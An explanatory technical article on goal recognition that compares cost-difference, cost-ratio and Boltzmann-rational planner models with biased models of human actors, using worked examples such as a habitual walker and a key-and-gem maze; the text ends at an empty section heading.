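# Goal recognition with models of suboptimal and biased human planners

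## What goal recognition is and why it assumes efficient planning

Goal recognition is the task of inferring which of several candidate goals an actor is pursuing from a partial record of its behaviour. The actor is the person or simulated agent being observed, and the recogniser is the system that makes the inference. A kitchen robot that sees someone fill a pan and fetch an onion might have to decide whether they are making stew or pasta. A security monitor that detects a few probes of a server might have to decide whether the intruder wants to steal files or vandalise the machine. The task is also called plan recognition or intention recognition, terms that Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) use interchangeably in *Planning as Goal Recognition*.

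Early recognisers relied on a plan library, a stored list of the known ways to reach each goal. Someone had to write the library and extend it for every new goal, and it failed when an actor found a way that nobody had entered. From 2009 onwards, researchers replaced the library with ordinary planning software, which uses a description of the world to work out the most efficient way to reach a goal. If the observed behaviour follows or stays close to the most efficient way to reach a goal, that is probably the actor's goal. The method needs no recordings of past behaviour, but it assumes that the actor plans efficiently, and people often do not.

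### The formal problem

In planning research, the state of the world is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, such as the onion being on the shelf and the stove being off. Each action has preconditions, effects that change these facts, and a cost of zero or more. A plan for a goal is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal costs less. When every action costs 1, an optimal plan is a shortest plan.

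Goal recognition is the inverse problem. The recogniser has the description of the world, the initial state, a finite set of candidate goals, a prior probability P(g) for each goal g, and a sequence O of observed actions. It computes the posterior P(g | O), the probability of each goal given the observations. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, gave a similar definition that covers task planning, route-finding and continuous motion. The elements of the definition have hardly changed since, and *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still uses a formulation from 2009.

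The observations usually have gaps. A plan fits them if it contains the observed actions in the observed order, with any number of other actions in between. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a fits the observations b, d, a but not b, d, c. Observability is the share of the actor's behaviour that the recogniser observes. Most work also assumes that the actor behaves as if nobody were watching, since recognising the goal of someone who tries to advertise or hide it is a different problem.

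Bayes' rule connects the pieces:

P(g | O) = α · P(O | g) · P(g)

Here α is whatever constant makes the posteriors sum to 1. The priors come with the problem, so everything else depends on P(O | g), the likelihood: how probable this behaviour would be if g were the goal. In principle it is a sum,

P(O | g) = Σ P(π | g), over all plans π for g that fit O.

To compute P(π | g), the recogniser needs a planner model, which is a theory of how an actor with goal g chooses among the available plans. If two recognisers have the same candidate goals, priors and observations but return different posteriors, their planner models must differ.

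### Two planner calls per goal

In the simplest planner model, the actor follows only optimal plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, kept only the candidate goals for which some optimal plan fits the observations. In their example, an actor starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observations are that the actor moves from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the method rules out C. They justified the restriction by saying that optimal plans are the possible behaviours of "a perfectly rational agent".

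This filter does not rank the remaining goals, and a single wasted step can eliminate the true one. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* replaced it with a version that assigns each goal a probability, which became the standard method. For each goal, it works as follows.

1. Add to the world description a marker fact that becomes true once the actor has performed all the observed actions in order.
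2. Ask a planner for the cheapest plan that reaches the goal with the marker true. Call its cost c(g, O).
3. Ask for the cheapest plan that reaches the goal with the marker false. Call its cost c(g, not O).
4. Subtract to get the cost difference, Δ(g) = c(g, O) − c(g, not O).

A large positive difference means that an actor with this goal would have had to go out of its way to behave as observed. To turn the difference into a likelihood, Ramírez and Geffner assumed that the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost. They then kept only the cheapest plan on each side, so that P(O | g) is proportional to exp(−β · c(g, O)) and P(not O | g) to exp(−β · c(g, not O)). The two probabilities must sum to 1, which gives

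P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(g))).

The rate parameter β is a positive number that sets how strongly the recogniser expects cheap plans. Near zero, all goals look equally likely.

Their own example supplies the numbers for a small calculation. An actor crosses an 11-by-11 grid in which straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2, and it wanders somewhat. After six steps, reaching goal A costs 7 + 3√2 ≈ 11.24 with the observed moves and 1 + 5√2 ≈ 8.07 without them, a cost difference of 3.17. For goal C the difference is 0.83. Suppose that A and C are the only candidates, with equal priors, and that β = 1. The likelihoods are then 1 / (1 + e^3.17) ≈ 0.040 for A and 1 / (1 + e^0.83) ≈ 0.304 for C, and dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of 0.12 and 0.88. With β = 0.1 the same walk gives 0.47 and 0.53. Nothing about the actor has changed between these two answers, only the recogniser's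 view of how closely actors stick to cheap plans. (The full example has six goals, and the actor is really going to E, which stands out only after step 11.)

Comparing against the lowest-cost plan that avoids the observations differs from comparing against the lowest-cost plan overall only when every optimal plan for the goal includes the observed actions. In that case the avoiding plan costs more. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with an actor who can move only horizontally and vertically and whose first move is up. One goal lies straight ahead, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right. Moving up first is optimal for all three, but only the goal straight ahead has no other optimal first move. Sidestepping first would add 2 to the cost of reaching that goal, so its cost difference is −2, while the difference for each side goal is 0. At β = 1, the goal straight ahead gets a posterior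 of 0.47 and the others get 0.27 each, which seems right.

The weaker part of the derivation is that it keeps only the best plan that fits the observations and the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four optimal plans and one of them fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half, though counting plans would give a quarter. Ramírez and Geffner point this out, and regard the shortcut as reasonable when better plans are much more likely than worse ones and the best plans are not tied.

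They tested the method in six domains, with between 10% and 100% of the actor's actions visible. In one domain, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With an exact planner and 10% of the actions, the true word was always among the top-ranked candidates, but on average six words tied for the top. With the whole plan visible, the average fell to 1.13. These are good results, although in four of the six domains the hidden behaviour was itself an optimal plan, so the actors were guaranteed to meet the recogniser's main assumption. The other two domains used suboptimal plans, which are less efficient than the best plan for the goal, and the method did well there too. But those plans were sampled in simulation, so they are weak evidence of how the method would handle the particular mistakes people make. Test data can also inherit quirks from the software that generated it. This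 is the "planner bias" in the title of *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, and it is different from bias in an actor.

### A ratio in place of a difference

In 2016 Vered, Kaminka and Biham, in *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, proposed a variant for continuous spaces and for observations that arrive one at a time. They called it goal mirroring, because the recogniser uses the same planner that it would use to act. The planner first computes an ideal plan for each goal, once. After each observation it computes only the cheapest way to finish from the actor's current position. The score of a goal is

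score(g) = cost of the ideal plan / (cost so far + cost of the cheapest way to finish),

and dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior. An actor exactly on course scores 1.

They preferred a ratio because a difference can mislead when costs are large. Suppose the same detour adds 2 steps to the route to each of two goals, one originally 4 steps away and the other 40. The cost difference is 2 for both, so with equal priors the Ramírez and Geffner formula gives them equal probability. The ratios are 4/6 and 40/42, which give posteriors of 0.41 and 0.59. A two-step detour matters less on a long journey, so favoring the distant goal makes some sense, though both formulas give strange results once an actor strays far from an efficient route.

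Vered and colleagues describe their method as "biased towards rationality" and defend the ratio partly because it agrees with how people judge the intentions of others. That agreement would be a good reason to use the ratio for imitating a human observer, but it does not establish that human actors stay close to an optimal plan.

### Inverse planning and Boltzmann rationality

Cognitive scientists arrived at much the same idea while studying how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that an observer carries a model of how a roughly rational actor plans, and runs it backwards with Bayes' rule to get from actions to goals. Their planner model works one action at a time. For each state s and goal g it computes Q(s, a), the negative of the expected cost of taking action a and then continuing well, and it sets

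P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a)).

This is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that the probability of a choice falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the alternatives. If one action has a cost 1 higher than another, the lower-cost action is e^β times as likely, which is about 2.7 times at β = 1 and about 20 times at β = 3. At β = 0, the two are equally likely. Multiplying the probabilities of successive actions gives the likelihood of a path. Ramírez and Geffner apply the same exponential rule to whole plans. Their version works with gaps in the observations and needs only two costs per goal, whereas inverse planning in this form needs a value for every action in every state.

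Both models assume an unbiased planner, meaning here that the actor follows an optimal plan or deviates from it only through random noise.

The best-known evidence for inverse planning is also about observers. In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched animated dots move through small mazes towards one of three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was at various points. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with several models. A model with a single fixed goal correlated with them at 0.82, and one in which the actor could change its goal on the way reached 0.97. The fixed-goal model fit best at β = 0.5, which implies a very noisy actor, because it could explain detours only as noise. The best value rose to 2.0 in the model that allowed changes of goal, since these explained much of what the first model had treated as noise.

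Goal recognition is a smaller task than inverse reinforcement learning, which uses recorded demonstrations to infer a reward function, meaning a numerical value for every state or action. Goal recognition only has to pick from a short list of known goals, usually based on part of one episode.

### Five ways to depart from the efficient plan

People depart from efficient plans for different reasons, and the reasons leave different traces. Consider someone walking to a grocery.

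| Kind of departure | On the way to the grocery | Likely to recur in the same situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | She takes a wrong turning and corrects it. | No |
| Limited planning effort | She thinks only as far as the next junction and walks into a dead end beyond it. | Yes, until she learns the street |
| Distorted valuation | She detours past a bakery and gives in to a cake she had resolved to skip. | Yes |
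| Wrong beliefs | She heads for an entrance that closed last week. | Yes, until she finds out |
| Habitual choice among equally good routes | She always goes through the park, though another way is just as short. | Yes |

The habitual walker's behaviour is optimal because she wastes nothing, but it is predictable in a way that an unbiased planner model misses. Which row a behaviour belongs in also depends on what the recogniser counts as a cost. Masters and Sardina note that an actor can look irrational only because it is "operating under an unanticipated cost model". If the walker enjoys the park and the recogniser counts only minutes, the recogniser's costs are wrong and she may not be biased.

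Boltzmann rationality describes the first row reasonably well, because slips are unsystematic and serious ones are presumably rarer than minor ones. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) gives an example of such a stray action, in which a cook making soup picks up a plate between chopping the onion and the next step. A recogniser that requires the goal to explain every action would reject soup, while one that allows for noise would only lower its probability a little.

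The other four rows conflict with the formula itself, so no choice of β can resolve them. Habit is the clearest case, and *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) illustrates it with a version of the park walk. The grocery lies to the north-east and the walker's workplace to the south-east, and she sets off east. Boltzmann rationality gives equal probability to options of equal cost, so if she is going to the grocery, she is as likely to start east as to go north through the park. Suppose it also gives a probability of one half to starting east for work. With equal priors, the posterior is then even for any value of β. But if she takes the park on nine grocery trips out of ten, the true likelihood of starting east for the grocery is 0.1, and the posterior for the workplace is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. The Boltzmann model misses this evidence because it does not account for her habit.

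Distorted valuation and wrong beliefs violate a different property of Boltzmann rationality, which is that for any positive β, a worse option is never more probable than a better one. The walker who thinks the old entrance is open will go there nearly every time, although it is the worse choice. Limited planning effort violates another property, that mistakes become rarer as they become more serious. A walker who looks only as far as the next junction makes a serious mistake as readily as a minor one if the consequences lie beyond that junction.

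A recogniser can always lower β until odd behaviour stops looking improbable. This protects it against overconfidence, but it also discards evidence from the actor's sensible actions and still treats errors as random when they in fact cluster in particular places. The alternative is a biased planner model, in which the actor departs from the unbiased planner in a systematic, predictable way.

Most recognisers have not taken that step. Elhadad and colleagues, who learn a planner model for each goal from demonstrations, say that existing methods often assume near-optimal actors and treat other behaviour as noise. For example, *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) compares the cost of an optimal plan with that of one constrained to contain the observations, and assigns high probability to goals that are "rational to pursue". Landmark methods, which *Zero-Shot Goal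 Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes, count how many of the actions required by every plan for a goal have already happened, so a detour does not directly count against the goal. But they contain no information about which detours people tend to make.

Systems built for people can make a milder version of the same assumption. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot that cooks with a person and infers which of 30 dishes the person has in mind. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using a bank of policies that describe how someone might make each dish. The bank can include longer ways of making a dish as well as the shortest, which is an advance on assuming a single optimal plan. But in the cooking simulations, the human's behaviour came from valid sequences of recipe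 steps, averaging 18.7 steps, and the goal predictor was trained on 10,000 such sequences per dish. The model therefore doesn't cover a cook who fetches the wrong ingredient, or who forgets one and serves the dish without it. In the two cooking trials with a physical robot, one of the researchers played the cook.

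## How the planner model changes the inferred goal

With only two candidate goals, A and B, Bayes' rule becomes

P(A | O) / P(B | O) = [P(A) / P(B)] · [P(O | A) / P(O | B)].

Behaviour supports one goal over another to the extent that it is more likely under that goal, however strange it is overall. An action with a probability of 5% under one goal and 1% under the other is fairly strong evidence for the first, while an action that is equally likely under both is no evidence for either. The two examples below use equal priors and invented probabilities.

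### A habit that breaks a tie

The walker was going to either the grocery or work, and her first step was east. Under an unbiased planner model, the posterior probability of each goal stayed at 0.5. Under a model that included her habit of starting only one in ten grocery trips by stepping east, the probability of work rose to 0.83.

The biased planner model also lets a recogniser identify the goal earlier. A recogniser that assumes an unbiased planner has to wait until she turns north or south at the corner, and that turn reveals her goal under either model. Elhadad and colleagues simulated a similar walk, and recognisers that had learned the habit identified the goal from as little as 20% of the route.

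A habit can make an actor's goal easier to infer, even for a recogniser that doesn't model the habit. If both destinations are equally likely, a walker without the habit starts east on half of her walks, while the habitual walker does so on only 30%. On the other 70%, the habitual walker's first step reveals her goal, because she starts north only when going to the grocery and south only when going to work.

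Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found something similar in *Human irrationality*, where a simulated robot inferred a driver's reward function from a merging manoeuvre. The four possible reward functions differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, and otherwise merged. Her behaviour gave the robot about as much information as it takes to narrow four possibilities to two. The robot could learn this from her because it had the correct model of her short-sightedness.

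### A mistake that points to the goal

The other example simplifies a maze from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), whose recogniser assumes that actors search only a limited way ahead. An actor has one single-use key and wants either a red gem, which lies in the open, or a blue gem, which is behind locked doors. A near door brings the actor closer to the blue gem but leads only to another locked door, while a door farther away opens onto a route that reaches the gem. The actor uses its key on the near door and can no longer reach the blue gem.

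An efficient planner would do this only by mistake. If its goal is the blue gem, the mistake ruins the plan, so suppose it has probability 0.01. If its goal is the red gem, the mistake wastes only a few steps, so suppose it has probability 0.05. With equal priors, the posterior probability of red is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or about 0.83.

If the actor instead plans only a few steps ahead, the near door looks like progress toward the blue gem, so an actor that wants the blue gem opens the door with probability 0.40. Short-sightedness gives an actor that wants the red gem no new reason to open the door, so that probability stays at 0.05. The posterior probability that the actor wants the blue gem is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89.

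| Observation | Planner model | Likelihoods | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker starts east | Unbiased | Work 0.50, grocery 0.50 | Work 0.50 |
| Walker starts east | Habit | Work 0.50, grocery 0.10 | Work 0.83 |
| Actor opens near door | Efficient, with slips | Blue 0.01, red 0.05 | Red 0.83 |
| Actor opens near door | Limited planning | Blue 0.40, red 0.05 | Blue 0.89 |

The biased model turns a tie into a preference in the walker's case, but here it reverses the ranking and identifies a goal that the actor will never reach. The standard cost-difference method cannot identify that goal, because no plan for the blue gem includes opening the near door. The lowest-cost plan that fits the observation therefore has infinite cost, and the likelihood of blue is zero for every positive value of β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this objection to planner-based recognisers, which assume that the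 actor can always still achieve its goal. The limitation matters especially for assistance, because someone whose plan has just failed is likely to need help.

The planner model also changes what we can infer from an action the actor does not take. If the actor walks past the near door, the efficient model leaves the probability that they want the blue gem at 0.51. The limited model lowers it to 0.39, since a short-sighted actor who wanted the blue gem would often have stopped there.

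### What a wrong model costs

These gains depend on the person actually having the bias. One way to measure a recogniser's mistakes is log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true goal. Complete confidence in the right goal scores 0, an even split between two goals scores 0.69, and high confidence in the wrong goal scores much more.

Consider only the walks that begin with an eastward step. If the habit is real, five in six of these walks end at work. The unbiased recogniser always gives 0.5 to the true goal, so its expected loss is 0.69. A recogniser that models the habit has an expected loss of

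(5/6) · (−ln 5/6) + (1/6) · (−ln 1/6) = 0.45.

If the habit is absent, only half of the walks end at work. The unbiased recogniser still scores 0.69, but the one that assumes a habit now scores

(1/2) · (−ln 5/6) + (1/2) · (−ln 1/6) = 0.99.

Modelling a habit the walker has improves the inference by 0.24, and assuming one she lacks worsens it by 0.29. If the recogniser had to use only one of the two models after the eastward step, it should assume the habit only if the probability that she has it is then above 0.55. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.67 before the step, because habitual walkers start east less often and the step is therefore evidence against the habit.

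The effect is larger in the key example. When a limited planner wastes the key, a recogniser that assumes efficiency has an expected loss of 1.61, against 0.35 for one with the correct model. Ignoring the observation and keeping the prior would give an expected loss of 0.69. Chan and colleagues found the same thing in simulated decision problems with ten states and two actions, where treating a systematically biased actor as Boltzmann-rational could give worse reward estimates than skipping inference altogether. In many cases, though, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still gave better estimates than the Boltzmann model, as did confusing a short planning horizon with steep discounting of later rewards.

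In the key example, assuming limited planning when the actor is efficient is just as serious as the opposite mistake when it matters, with an expected loss of 1.85 against 0.45. But it matters less often because, if the two goals are equally likely, an efficient actor wastes the key in 3% of episodes and a limited one in 22.5%. The choice of model therefore depends as much on how often the revealing behaviour occurs as on the size of the resulting error.

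In simulations in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), reward inference that assumed an optimal actor did badly when the actor was noisy, and inference that assumed a noisy actor did badly when there was no noise. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. A low β wastes some evidence, but a high β makes the likelihood of the true reward fall exponentially when the actor makes a mistake.

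Being too confident in a habit is dangerous for the same reason. If the recogniser assumed that the walker never starts east for the grocery, and the walker then did so, the recogniser would assign the true goal a probability of zero and its log loss would be infinite. A model of a biased planner should therefore leave some probability for behaviour that breaks the habit.

Comparing accuracy across different actors can hide the errors caused by a wrong planner model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their recogniser on gem mazes, with three-quarters of each episode visible. It ranked the true goal first 73% of the time when the actors matched its planner model, and 80% of the time when they planned optimally. The goals of optimal actors may be easier to infer, so the higher figure does not show that mismatch helps. Measuring the effect of a wrong model on accuracy requires running two recognisers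 on the same actors.

It is harder to say how accurate a planner model must be. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small difference between the real and assumed behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs an actor whose behaviour differs from the model exactly at the observed actions, which seems unlikely in practice. They also proved a bound on the error that assumes behaviour responds smoothly to the reward, in a sense that rules out such constructions. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the two behaviours, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Several simulated biases fitted this pattern, although they also give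 a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

Goal recognition chooses from a short list of goals instead of inferring a continuous reward, but small errors in the planner model can still accumulate. Suppose the model overstates the likelihood ratio by 10% at every step, always in favour of the same goal. After 30 steps, the posterior odds are wrong by a factor of about 17. Random errors would partly cancel, but errors from an unmodelled bias probably would not.

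### Averaging over planner models

A recogniser does not have to commit to one planner model. It can give each model m a prior probability P(m) and average the likelihoods:

P(g | O) ∝ P(g) · Σ P(m) · P(O | g, m), summing over all models m.

This version assumes that the actor's goal and the model that describes the actor are independent. Statisticians call the approach Bayesian model averaging. A 1999 tutorial, *Bayesian Model Averaging*, recommended it because analysts become overconfident when they pick one model and treat it as true.

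If the recogniser assigns the walker's habit a probability of one half, the averaged likelihood of starting east for the grocery is 0.3, and the posterior for work is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.63. Averaging the two models' posteriors would give 0.67, which is too high because it ignores the eastward step's evidence against the habit.

| Recogniser's assumption | Expected log loss if the habit is real | Expected log loss if it is absent |
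|---|---|---|
| No habit | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Habit | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Average of the two | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Averaging the two models is never the best choice once the true model is known, but it captures over half of the possible gain with little risk. If the habit really has a prior probability of one half, averaging also has the lowest expected loss after an eastward step, at 0.66, compared with 0.69 for the unbiased model and 0.79 for the habit model.

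A model with a small prior can determine the inferred goal if it explains a surprising action much better than the other models do. In the key example, blue becomes the most probable goal once limited planning has a prior of just over 10%. When that prior is 50%, blue's probability is 0.80. A goal recogniser for people should therefore probably include models of common mistakes, even if each has a low prior.

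The weights can also improve with experience. Each grocery trip that starts north is 1.8 times as likely with the habit as without it. After four such trips with a known destination, the probability of the habit rises from 0.5 to 0.91. If the actor then steps east, the probability that the goal is work is 0.79. In a simulation, *More Than Irrational* (2025) recovered the limits of an actor's memory from fewer than 100 observed steps, so some kinds of bias may not take long to learn.

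Robotics already uses averaging. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that predicts where people are walking. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to every combination of a goal and a value of β, then updates these probabilities after each movement. In a grocery-store illustration, β can be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. But these models are all Boltzmann-rational, so averaging them would still leave the habitual walker's posterior at 0.5. Averaging is only useful if at least one of the models includes the relevant bias.

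Other work averages over a wider range of possibilities. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), a simulated observer considers every pairing of a goal with a belief about which wizard holds an amulet. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) puts a prior on whole policies, which are complete rules for what a person does in each situation, and updates it during a single episode. Because a policy links choices over time, seeing a systematic deviation once makes the same deviation more likely later, whereas under independent noise its probability would stay the same. The method predicted human behaviour as well as imitation learning did, with far less data, but it was tested on predicting actions, not on recognising goals.

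Averaging has a further problem when none of the models is true, as is normal with people. Suppose the walker starts east on 30% of grocery trips, but the recogniser considers only 10% and 50%. Over 100 trips with 30 eastward starts, the 50% model makes the record more than a thousand times as likely as the 10% model does, so Bayesian averaging gives it nearly all the weight, even though an equal mixture of the two would correctly predict 30%. For such cases, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommended stacking, which chooses the weights that best predict observations left out of the fitting. Here it would keep both models. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) adopts stacking for the same reason, in a system where a language model writes the candidate statistical models. Using stacking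 for goal recognition would require records of past behaviour with known goals, which may not exist for a new actor.

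## Lowering confidence when behaviour looks irrational

Averaging and stacking both require an explicit model of the bias. A simpler remedy is to keep the unbiased planner model and lower β when the actor's behaviour fits none of the candidate goals well, which flattens the posterior. Masters and Sardina proposed this in 2019, after finding that the probabilities given by the two standard formulas can move in the wrong direction when the actor wastes effort.

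### Waste when the goal is unknown

Ordinarily, a plan is wasteful if it takes more effort than the actor's goal requires. A recogniser cannot apply that test because the goal is unknown. In Masters and Sardina's example, a cook may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasted effort for the eggs and the soup but efficient for the boiled potatoes, so it is no sign of irrationality. Heating the oven is irrational because it is useless for all three dishes. Getting out the frying pan, then peeling potatoes, then opening a can of soup is also irrational, because some of that work is unnecessary whichever dish the cook is making.

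Two definitions make this precise. As before, c(g, O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for goal g that fits the observations O.

- Observations O′ are *strictly less rational* than O if c(g, O′) is greater than c(g, O) for every candidate goal.
- They are *uniformly less rational* if, in addition, the increase is the same for every goal.

Walking in a circle back to the same spot is uniformly less rational than standing still, and zigzagging to a spot is uniformly less rational than taking an available straight line. The extra steps are equally wasteful whichever goal the actor has, so they should not strengthen the case for any goal.

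### Why the standard formulas go wrong

Masters and Sardina tested the formulas on an 11-by-11 grid with three goals, whose cheapest routes from the start cost 12.07, 10 and 9.07. The actor walks to a cell on an optimal route to the first goal, the farthest of the three. It then repeatedly walks a loop that costs 17.66 and returns to the same cell. On the first visit the cost differences are 0, 4.14 and 8.83, and every loop adds 17.66 to all three.

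With β = 0.1, the Ramírez and Geffner formula gives the first goal a probability of 0.420 on the first visit, 0.466 after one loop, and 0.482 by the tenth visit. The leading goal's probability rises even though the only new evidence is that the actor is walking in circles.

The cause is the 1 in the denominator of 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ)). When the cost differences are small, the 1 makes up a large part of each denominator and brings the likelihoods closer together. On the first visit the denominators for the first two goals are 2 and 2.51, so the first goal is 1.26 times as likely as the second. As the loops accumulate, the exponentials become much larger than the 1, and the ratio rises towards exp(0.1 × 4.14), or 1.51. Masters and Sardina proved that this happens whenever one goal leads and the observations become uniformly less rational. At β = 1 the effect also occurs but is easy to miss,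 because the leading goal's probability starts at 0.969 and can rise only to 0.984.

Dropping the 1 fixes this particular fault. The likelihood is then proportional to exp(−β · Δ), so adding the same amount to every cost difference doesn't change the normalised probabilities. At β = 0.1, the first goal gets a probability of 0.482 on every visit.

The cost-ratio formula of Vered and colleagues fails differently. Uniform waste adds the same amount to the denominator of every goal's ratio. Once the denominators are large and nearly equal, the ranking depends only on the numerators, which are the costs of the ideal plans, so the most expensive goal ranks first. By Masters and Sardina's second theorem, enough uniform waste will put the more expensive of any two goals ahead. If an actor circles the starting cell and never sets off, the formula gives the farthest goal a probability of 0.361 after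 one loop and 0.370 after two. With more loops the probability approaches 12.07 / (12.07 + 10 + 9.07), or 0.388, which is that goal's share of the three route costs.

A zigzagging path causes a more practical problem. With β = 1, the Ramírez and Geffner formula gives the third goal a probability of 0.98 at one point on the path and the first goal more than 0.99 a little later. Each answer is defensible given only the actor's position at that point. But the reversal is also some evidence that the actor's movements are a poor guide to its goal, and the formula with a fixed β does not use this evidence.

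### A rate parameter that adjusts itself

Masters and Sardina's remedy combines the two formulas. The ratio makes a poor posterior, but its largest value is a useful measure of how efficient the behaviour could possibly be. They call this the rationality measure:

RM(O) = the largest value, over all goals g, of c(g) / c(g, O),

where c(g) is the cost of the cheapest plan for g with no observations to fit. The measure is 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one goal, and it falls only when the behaviour is wasteful for all of them. The posterior is then

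P(g | O) = α · P(g) · exp(−β · Δ(g)), with β = RM(O)^γ.

The positive constant γ sets how quickly confidence falls.

On the looping path, one loop reduces the measure to 12.07 / (12.07 + 17.66), or 0.406. With γ = 2, β becomes 0.165. The three goals then have weights of 1, exp(−0.165 × 4.14) = 0.505 and exp(−0.165 × 8.83) = 0.233, so the first goal's probability falls from 0.984 before the loop to 1 / 1.738, or 0.575. By the tenth visit it is close to one third (Masters and Sardina report 0.338, though their formula gives 0.341).

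| Visit to the cell | Ramírez and Geffner, β = 0.1 | Cost ratio | Self-adjusting, γ = 1 | Self-adjusting, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.420 | 0.452 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Second | 0.466 | 0.416 | 0.824 | 0.575 |
| Third | 0.479 | 0.406 | 0.688 | 0.430 |
| Tenth | 0.482 | 0.393 | 0.438 | 0.341 |

*Probability of the first goal. The column for γ = 1 applies the same formula to the same path.*

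On the zigzag the leading goal still changes at every point, but with much less conviction.

| Point on the zigzag | Leading goal | Ramírez and Geffner, β = 1 | Self-adjusting, γ = 2 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.969 | 0.984 | 1 |
| 2 | Third | 0.984 | 0.628 | 0.226 |
| 3 | Second | 0.605 | 0.389 | 0.172 |
| 4 | First | 0.995 | 0.602 | 0.153 |
| 5 | Third | 0.607 | 0.364 | 0.072 |

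The method adds little computation. It needs c(g) as well as the two costs in the original formula, but c(g) does not depend on the observations, so a planner can compute it once in advance. For route-finding, *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) had already shown that a simpler cost-difference formula gives identical results in less than half the time, except under one set of conditions.

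Masters and Sardina state as a theorem that when observations become strictly less rational, the gap between any two goals' probabilities narrows. Their own tables include a counterexample. Between the third and fourth points of the zigzag, the cost of reaching every goal rises, yet the top probability increases from 0.389 to 0.602 because the actor has moved decisively towards the first goal. The leading goal's advantage does shrink when the waste is uniform.

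A second weakness is that β can never exceed 1, and the effect of a β of 1 depends on the unit of cost. If we measured the looping path in half-steps, every cost difference would double, but the rationality measure would stay the same because it is a ratio. The first goal's probability after one loop would then be 0.76 instead of 0.58 for the same walk. Multiplying β by a constant fitted to real behaviour would fix this, but it would add another number to choose.

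Confidence can also stay low after the actor starts behaving rationally again. If the actor makes one loop and then takes an optimal path to the first goal, c(g, O) for that goal stays at 29.73, so β stays at 0.165 to the end. The posterior can still recover, because the other goals' cost differences grow, but the recogniser discounts every later step as heavily as if the actor were still wandering. Masters and Sardina left restoring confidence to future work.

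### Doubt without a better answer

With equal priors, the self-adjusting formula always ranks the goals in the same order as the Ramírez and Geffner formula. In both, a goal with a lower cost difference has a higher probability, and changing β only widens or narrows the gaps between the probabilities. With unequal priors the order can change, since lowering β moves the posterior back towards the priors. If the first goal in the loop example had a prior of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each, the second goal would lead by the third visit, but it would be ahead of the first only because of its higher prior.

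The formula also makes little use of the actor's history. When a recogniser sees every step of a route, c(g, O) is the cost so far plus the cost of the lowest-cost way to finish. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels. *Expecting the unexpected* (Masters and Sardiña, 2021), the journal extension of this work, used the new formula to strengthen an earlier result about recognisers that use only the actor's latest position. The earlier claim was that such a recogniser ranks the goals as the full method does, and the extension showed that it also gives the same probabilities. Letting β adjust makes the history matter again, but only through the total wasted effort. The answer still doesn't depend on where the actor made its mistakes or whether it makes the same kind each time, which is the evidence a biased planner model uses.

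Lowering β can fail in the key-and-gem maze when an actor that wants the blue gem wastes its key. Suppose that reaching the red gem normally takes 10 steps, but takes 14 if the actor opens the near door first. The rationality measure is then 10/14, or 0.71, and with γ = 2, β falls to 0.51, as designed. But the blue gem has a likelihood of zero at any positive β, so the recogniser still gives the red gem, which is the wrong goal, a probability of 1.

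In other cases β does not fall. The walker who habitually goes through the park wastes nothing, so her measure stays at 1 whichever way she sets off. And if a temptation draws someone off her route, the detour may happen to be an efficient way to another candidate goal. The measure would again be 1, because it takes the best case over all the goals. This is more likely when the list of candidate goals is longer.

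### Tests with people

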